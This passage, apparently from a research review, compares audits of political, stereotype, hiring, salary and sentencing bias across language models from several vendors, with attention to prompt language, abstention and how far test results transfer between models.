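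Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning weakens the preferences, from 0.432 in base models to 0.346 in tuned models. This result is doubtful because the effect size is only 0.086, they give the same two figures for a different measure, and at one point they describe the preferences as weaker in base models. The direction of the preferences is more reliable, since base and tuned models favoured the same groups.

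The audit left out commercial models such as GPT and Gemini because testing them at this scale would have cost too much. Its scores may also partly reflect shared knowledge. North Korea had the lowest score of any country (−1.26), and models trained on entirely different but accurate news reports might also give it a low score.

### The language of the prompt and the developer's country

The exceptions about China in IssueBench led to a closer comparison. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, took 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from news coverage. They had two American and two Chinese models write about them in English and in Chinese, at temperature 0. Subtracting the percentage of critical texts from the percentage of favourable ones gives these results:

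| | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

In English, all four models wrote more critical texts than favourable ones about China. In Chinese, only one of them did, and GPT-4o mini was among the three that did not. On American issues, the two American models were favourable on balance in both languages and the two Chinese models were critical.

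Changing the language shifted the answers slightly more (average JSD 0.066) than changing the developer's country did (0.056). Both averages are about three times the largest in IssueBench. The two results are compatible because all 60 of Lim and Röttger's issues concerned China or the United States, and the largest differences in IssueBench were also about China.

This seems to conflict with the named-entity audit, where writing in a country's own language didn't help that country. Russian names scored −0.031 in Russian and 0.001 in English. Elbouanani and colleagues write that Chinese names also did worse in Chinese, but their figures don't clearly show this. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, because opinions learned from Chinese-language articles have much more room to affect an essay about Xi Jinping's approach to governance than a response to a sentence that already contains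 the answer.

Language models don't always side with their developers' governments on foreign policy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT vote as United Nations delegates on 5,602 resolutions from 1946 to 2012. They compared these votes with those of 200 real delegations, correcting for chance agreement. The two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, disagreed with China's votes, and GPT disagreed with them more strongly. Gemini was the only model that disagreed with the United States, which ranked 181st among the delegations by agreement with Gemini. Many of the resolutions date from the Cold War, so these results are weak evidence about current disputes.

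Models can also react differently to the same change of language. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) put the 62 statements of the Political Compass to 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Most models gave economically left-wing and socially libertarian answers. GPT models answered this way in English but gave more authoritarian answers in Pakistani languages, while Claude remained libertarian.

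The details of the shift are uncertain. Nadeem and colleagues describe the GPT models' new position as authoritarian-left in some places, but report authoritarian-right shifts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini in Urdu. They also used the original statements in English but culturally adapted ones in the other languages, so the content of the questions changed along with the language. The classifier that scored the answers may also have been less accurate in Balochi than in English. The study gives good reason to repeat an English audit in other languages, but its results are a poor basis for estimating how far any model will shift.

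### Multiple-choice answers and refusals

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, appear to contradict IssueBench most directly. They asked ten models multiple-choice questions on 20 topics, five times each, at default sampling settings. The options usually ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and also included "neutral" and "refused". They scored each answer from −1 to 1 and defined the distance between two models as half the average difference between their scores on the same questions. The GPT models were close to each other, but the two models within each of the Llama, DeepSeek and IBM Granite families were not.

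The averages by topic look much less divided. Here a positive number means support for the position named, and 1 is the strongest possible:

| Position | Lowest of the ten models | Highest of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ inclusion | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Women's rights | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Environmentalism | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Abortion rights | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Secularism | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Socialism | 0.05 | 0.29 |
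| Individualism | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| Free speech over social harmony | −0.16 | 0.15 |

All ten models leaned the same way on the first six topics, though some leaned more strongly than others. They leaned in different directions only on topics where every model's average was close to zero. Kour and colleagues describe the smaller Llama model as leaning conservative, but when they questioned it directly, its averages on women's rights, abortion, immigration and the other social topics were all progressive. On most of these topics, though not on abortion, its averages were less progressive than the larger Llama model's.

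Refusals account for some of the distance between models. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo answered only 9% of the time, GPT-4o 24% and Llama 3.3 70B 100%. The distance measure counts a refusal as 0, the same as a neutral answer, so two models can be far apart because one declined to answer, and the GPT models may look alike partly because both refuse so often.

When prompted to reason before choosing, the GPT models refused much less often and the ten models became more alike. The average strength of their answers ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.36 to 0.79 for direct questions. An auditor who compares political opinions should therefore report both how often each model answers and which side its answers favor.

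Kour and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's opinions were not notably similar to GPT's. But Mansour and Heckel's classifier had trouble telling DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's on one set of prompts. If DeepSeek did learn from GPT-4o's answers, it seems to have picked up more of GPT-4o's style than of its opinions.

### Patterns across topics

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found more similarity within families than Kour and colleagues did. They studied groups of AI agents that all ran on the same model. Each agent received a list of the opinions the others supported, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels", and chose one itself. The probability that it chose opinion A followed this curve:

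P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here *m* is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* is the model's own bias. If *h* is 0.3, the model is equally likely to choose either opinion when *m* is −0.3, so a 65% to 35% majority for B cancels out its preference for A.

The researchers estimated *h* for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, including six non-political pairs such as cats or dogs. For most pairs of models, the biases correlated positively across topics. The correlations were stronger between models from the same family than between models from different developers. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had intermediate correlations with the open models.

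This fits with the results of Kour and colleagues because the two studies use different measures. Kour and colleagues use a distance measure, which counts differences in overall strength that a correlation ignores. If one Llama model supports every progressive position mildly and another supports the same positions strongly, the two can correlate perfectly and still be far apart. The two studies also tested mostly different model families.

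Two models that lean the same way on an issue can still respond differently to an opposing majority. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and Llama 3.1 8B agents moved the same way. When about 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly all the Gemma groups kept it, but the Llama groups still moved towards self-identification. Testing the models on single answers would not have shown this difference.

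### Averages and single issues

An auditor who finds that one chatbot opposes a particular policy should test other models on that policy, however well they agree in general. *MillStone* (2025) first tested five models from Google, Anthropic and Meta on 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. It then tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and the smaller versions of both on only ten issues, chosen because the first five models strongly disagreed on them. Someone who saw only those ten would think that models have little in common politically, while an average over all 107 could easily hide those disagreements.

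The test format can also matter more than the choice of model. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same model often took one stance in a multiple-choice test and another in open writing. Tasks that supply the content leave a model less room to take a stance. When Zhang and colleagues had their four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports, most summaries were about equally close to left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini's were slightly closer to right-leaning coverage and GPT's to left-leaning coverage. So a finding from a political questionnaire may not hold for news summaries, even for the same model.

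### Shared web text or similar post-training

If web text causes the models to agree, base models should already agree, and their stances should change with the language they learned from. If post-training causes it, models should become more alike after tuning, and a company with different aims should be able to produce a model that leans another way. There is some evidence for each explanation.

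The named-entity audit supports the first explanation, because base models favoured the same politicians and countries as tuned ones. GPT-4o mini's change of stance on China also supports it. OpenAI probably didn't train the model to favour China only when someone writes in Chinese, so the stance more likely came from the Chinese text it learned from. Walker and Timoneda explained the gap between Polish and Swedish answers about abortion in the same way. The differences between Chinese and American models are harder to attribute. Chinese developers may use more Chinese text, but they also control post-training and the filters on the finished product. Lim and Röttger mention reports that DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later refused them, a change that probably had little to do with web text.

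The evidence that post-training causes the bias is stronger for the left-leaning tilt on American policy. In the comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues, three base models started with different political positions, but after tuning all three were close to strong Democrats. The companies may not have intended this. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. Companies with similar, widely accepted aims could therefore produce the same tilt independently, even if they trained their models on different web pages.

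Grok is a useful test because xAI has presented it as an alternative to other companies' chatbots. AInauten's *AI altering meaning of users drafts on issues from abortion to climate*, a summary of a Guardian report, describes how researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute tested AI writing and summary tools from five companies. On topics such as feminism, climate and gun control, the tools from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral usually made drafts more liberal, whereas Grok on X leaned to the right. If Grok was trained on much the same public web text, as seems likely, shared text isn't enough to give every finished product the same lean. The difference could come from post-training, instructions in the product or posts on X in the training data, and the summary doesn't separate these.

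Outside researchers could run a more decisive test by using the IssueBench issues on the base and tuned versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen. They would give the base models the opening lines of an article to continue instead of a request. If the base models' texts already took the same sides, web text would better explain the direction of the bias. If the base models' texts took different sides but the tuned models' texts agreed, post-training would explain it, and an auditor would learn more about an untested model from its developer's guidelines than from knowing it was trained on Common Crawl.

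## Stereotypes and decisions about people compared across models

Two models that decline to answer a question about race or gender will look equally unbiased. This matters more for stereotypes than for political opinions, because some stereotype tests count declining as the right answer. Declining is rarely an option in decisions about people, such as whom to interview or how long to imprison someone.

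### Thirty models on one stereotype test

Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared models on the stereotype test BBQ. The 2025 version of their study covers 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families, including base and tuned versions of many open models. BBQ has ambiguous questions, for which the right answer is "unknown", and questions whose answer is given in the text.

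The main score compares answers that fit a stereotype with all answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the researchers shrink this score according to how often the model correctly answers "unknown":

s_ambiguous = (1 − accuracy) × s

They multiply both scores by 100, so 100 means that every answer fits the stereotype, −100 means that every answer goes against it, and 0 means no lean either way. These are the ambiguous scores of several models, averaged over gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion:

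| | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.45 | 4.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.78 | −0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.59 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.25 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 | – | 2.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 | – | −4.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 0.21 |

Even the direction of the bias can change from one version of a model to the next. Llama 3 8B leaned against the stereotypes before tuning and Llama 3.1 8B leaned strongly towards them. Gemini's average also changed sign, although both versions leaned against the stereotypes about nationality. The Gemini figures need some caution because Jeong and colleagues describe the models as abstaining heavily, but by their formula the two scores imply that Gemini answered "unknown" to only about a quarter of the ambiguous questions.

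The formula can also give very different models the same score. Suppose one model answers "unknown" 90% of the time and picks the stereotyped person in 80% of its other answers. Its lean is 60, which the formula shrinks to 6. A second model never answers "unknown" and picks the stereotyped person 53% of the time, so its score is also 6. The first model would be far more biased in a product that required it to name someone.

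For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning changed both parts of the score. The share of "unknown" answers rose from about 40% to 70%, and the lean in the remaining answers fell from 31.37 to 4.78. The increase in "unknown" answers alone would have lowered the score only to about 9. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, tuning raised the ambiguous score from about 12 to more than 15.

Nine tuned models from Meta, Google and OpenAI averaged within one point of zero on the ambiguous questions. On the questions whose text supplies the answer, all nine leaned slightly towards stereotypes about nationality and slightly against those about ethnicity, and all but one leaned towards stereotypes about religion. This may be a real similarity between vendors, but it could also come from the questions, which were the same for all nine models. If some religion questions are harder when the right answer goes against the stereotype,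 every model would make the same kind of mistake.

### When the model can't answer "unknown"

Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, a set of about a million questions that name two people and offer no "unknown" option. GPT-4o mini often chose "unknown" on BBQ, but on UnQover it picked women more often than men. The tuned version of Gemma 3 12B picked men more often. The two models look almost identical on ambiguous BBQ questions, so an auditor who used only those questions would miss this difference.

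These counts show whom a model picked, but not whether the choice fitted a stereotype. A model that picks women for both "Who is kind?" and "Who is a criminal?" is skewed towards picking women, but isn't necessarily following a stereotype. Some models, including the tuned Llama 3 70B, refused to choose even on UnQover.

Abstention also makes the usual measures of similarity misleading. Suppose two models answer "unknown" 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the first picks the woman four times out of five, and the second picks the man just as often. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answers is only 0.014. If both had to choose and kept the same preferences, it would be 0.28.

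Model families differ in how much tuning makes them abstain. On ambiguous gender questions, tuning changed 73% of Gemma 2 9B's answers from a person to "unknown", compared with 11% for Llama 2 7B. Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly hides the bias, partly because the models' internal activity on these prompts hardly changed. But that activity reflects everything the model does with a prompt, so it is weak evidence about stereotypes. The UnQover results are a better reason to doubt that tuning removes the bias.

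As with political opinions, an auditor should report abstentions separately from which way the other answers lean. Abstentions are part of what users get if the product lets the model answer "can't tell", but the forced-choice result is the relevant one when the product needs a name, a score, or a yes or no.

### Who gets the interview

Many early audits of hiring used GPT models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites two that found racial and gender disparities when GPT models ranked résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether similar results hold for other models. They gave 14 models from eight developers more than 24,000 pairs of invented applicants for real American jobs. The two applicants in a pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White, and the model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. A second set of pairs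 varied gender.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the newer models, including those from other companies, significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of the 13 significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and ten of the 12 tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

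Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training after 2023, but one old model, GPT-3.5, can't show what its whole generation was like. The evidence on GPT-3.5 also conflicts, since JobFair, a 2024 study of ten models, found it biased against men in all three industries tested. Either the model version or the task must have made a difference.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found bias in the same direction as in the newer models in Gao's audit, but only with some prompts. The researchers told GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, the three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared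 when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black people over White people and women over men. Removing Meta's statements about diversity made little difference. The models' written reasoning didn't help reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who had tested a second vendor's model with only the simple prompt would have wrongly concluded that the bias didn't carry over to that model.

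The preference for women also appears outside English. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them from 1 to 10. Women's names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. The effect, measured in standard deviations of the difference within each pair, was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3. Hoffstedde and colleagues describe the bias as significant across all five models, but for Llama 3.3 70B the effect was 0.07 and not significant. Telling the models to ignore gender reduced the effect somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, but in Llama the effect rose to 0.13.

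These results agree with the 29-model study by Wang, Shen and Thaler. They also agree with a study by Rozado, cited by Hoffstedde and colleagues, in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. The evidence on race is less consistent. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a large 2025 experiment in which models scored women higher but Black men lower. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an audit of 750,000 prompts in which White women's names were favoured.

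### Tasks and wording that reverse the direction

A model can favour women for interviews and still suggest higher pay for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that signalled different genders and ethnic groups. The models estimated a salary, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In both roles, all five suggested salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Race gaps were much less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

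GPT-4o mini appears in two of these audits with opposite results. In Gao's, it chose women for interviews 1.85 points more often than men. In Keita's, it gave the male versions about $900 more. But the male and female résumés in the salary study also used different descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues separated the two influences in a further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models. These are the effects on the ordinary recruiter's estimate:

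| | Man's name, title and pronouns | Words typical of men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% |

In GPT-4o mini, the words explain the men's advantage, so the two audits don't really conflict. In the other three models, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate. DeepSeek's newer V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points in Gao's interviews, so for DeepSeek the direction may depend on the task. One possible reason is that a model asked to estimate pay is partly predicting what people earn, and men earn more on average.

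The wording of a job advertisement also affects how models score applicants. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six open models gave women lower scores when the advertisement used assertive language, and language about community partly reversed this. Coded language that suggested exclusion lowered the scores of non-White applicants. The six included Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and other models from these families favoured women or Black applicants in Gao's audit. An auditor checking whether a hiring result holds for another vendor's model should therefore use the same task and advertisement, then repeat the test with at least one other advertisement.

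Some newer models show hardly any gap. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5. In a form of abstention, the models ranked four applications equal every time when only the name differed. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models treat race differently from other details. When the applications also varied in quality, the models ranked them without ties, and there was still no significant racial gap in hiring. In yes-or-no decisions, the average gap between Black and White names across the five models was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out an average gap much above half a point.

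### Prison sentences

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, studied sentencing, where the stakes are far higher. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. Varying 65 kinds of detail produced 177,100 versions of the facts. Sixteen models then acted as the judge, and the researchers compared the sentences each model gave for different versions of the same case.

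The main test covered 96 changes, so at a 10% threshold an unbiased model would still show about ten significant effects. Hu and colleagues therefore checked whether each model had more than chance would produce, and 14 of 15 models did at temperature 0. The check treats the comparisons as independent although they reuse the same judgments, so it probably overstates the certainty somewhat.

Models from China and the United States showed no consistent difference in how biased they were, and neither newer nor larger models were less biased. This supports the claim that such biases exist across vendors, but it doesn't show that the vendors' models are biased about the same things. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age in only one. Where the defendant's sex or rural registration mattered, models generally gave women shorter sentences and rural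 defendants longer ones, as earlier studies had found for human judges.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the number of statistically significant biases in the 12 models tested, but this doesn't mean the models became fairer, because their answers also became more random and noise makes a real effect harder to detect. An effect three standard errors from zero is clearly significant, but if noise doubles the standard error, the same effect is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and is no longer significant. Counting significant biases therefore makes a model with more random answers look better than a more consistent one. An auditor comparing vendors should instead compare the size of each effect and its margin of error.

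### Whether test cases can be reused

Most pairs of prompts reveal no bias, so it would save a lot of work if the pairs that reveal bias in one model also revealed it in others. In *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) tested this on five models that label financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They changed words for gender, race or physical characteristics in nearly 17,000 sentences, which gave 125,161 pairs. A pair revealed bias if the change altered the label.

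Three of the models were small classifiers, which can only choose a label. Fewer than 1% of pairs revealed bias in each model, and over 94% of those pairs were the same for all three. Two of them, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa, changed their label on exactly the same pairs. That is surprising for models with different designs, and someone should check it before relying on the figure.

The other two models, FinMA and FinGPT, generate text. Between 3% and 6% of pairs revealed bias in them, but only nine pairs did so in both. If the two sets of pairs were unrelated, roughly 240 to 300 would overlap by chance. The two models are evidently sensitive to different kinds of sentence, even though both started from Llama 2 7B. Sharing a base model made models somewhat more alike in the cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, but here it did not help predict which inputs would reveal bias.

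Of the pairs that exposed bias in FinMA, at least 4,000 in all, nine (about 0.2%) also changed FinGPT's label. An auditor who tested FinGPT on only those pairs would have concluded that it was almost free of bias, even though its rate on the full set was about 6%.

Hadj Kacem and colleagues also sorted the pairs by how much each one changed DistilRoBERTa's probabilities, then tested the larger models on the pairs with the biggest changes first. For FinMA, the first 20% of pairs contained 73% of those that revealed bias, compared with the 20% expected from a random order. For FinGPT, the sorting was worse than a random order, finding about 6 percentage points fewer of the pairs that revealed bias after 40% had been tested.

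Reused cases are therefore useful for finding examples of bias with little effort, particularly in closely related classifiers. They can't show how common a bias is in a new model, or that the bias is absent. The auditor needs a random sample from the full set of prompts to answer those questions, and can test it alongside the reused cases and report the two sets of results separately.

### What recurs across vendors, and what newer models change

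Interview decisions are the best evidence that models share a direction of bias. Gao's audit includes newer models from eight developers, and each developer's models favoured Black names on average, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The 95% prediction interval for a ninth developer runs from 2.2 points in favour of Black applicants to 0.4 points in favour of White ones. Another recent model would therefore probably favour Black names on this task or show almost no gap. The interval does not apply to salaries or to job advertisements with different wording.

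The size of the gap differs between models, even within the same family. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points and Llama 3.3 70B by only 0.16. The evidence for a shared pattern across groups is also weak. The small biases that nine models share on BBQ may come from the questions, and in the salary study the order of the ethnic groups was only moderately similar between models.

Newer models are often closer to neutral, but release date doesn't reliably predict bias. GPT-5 mini showed almost no bias on ambiguous BBQ questions, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear racial or gender gap in Gao's interviews. But GLM-5.1, the most recent model in Gao's audit, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, more than any other model except Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3.5 had a significant gap of 1.04 points in the same audit, but was one of five models in which Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap overall.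 An auditor with an old result from GPT-3.5 would need to repeat the test on current models to know even which group they favour.
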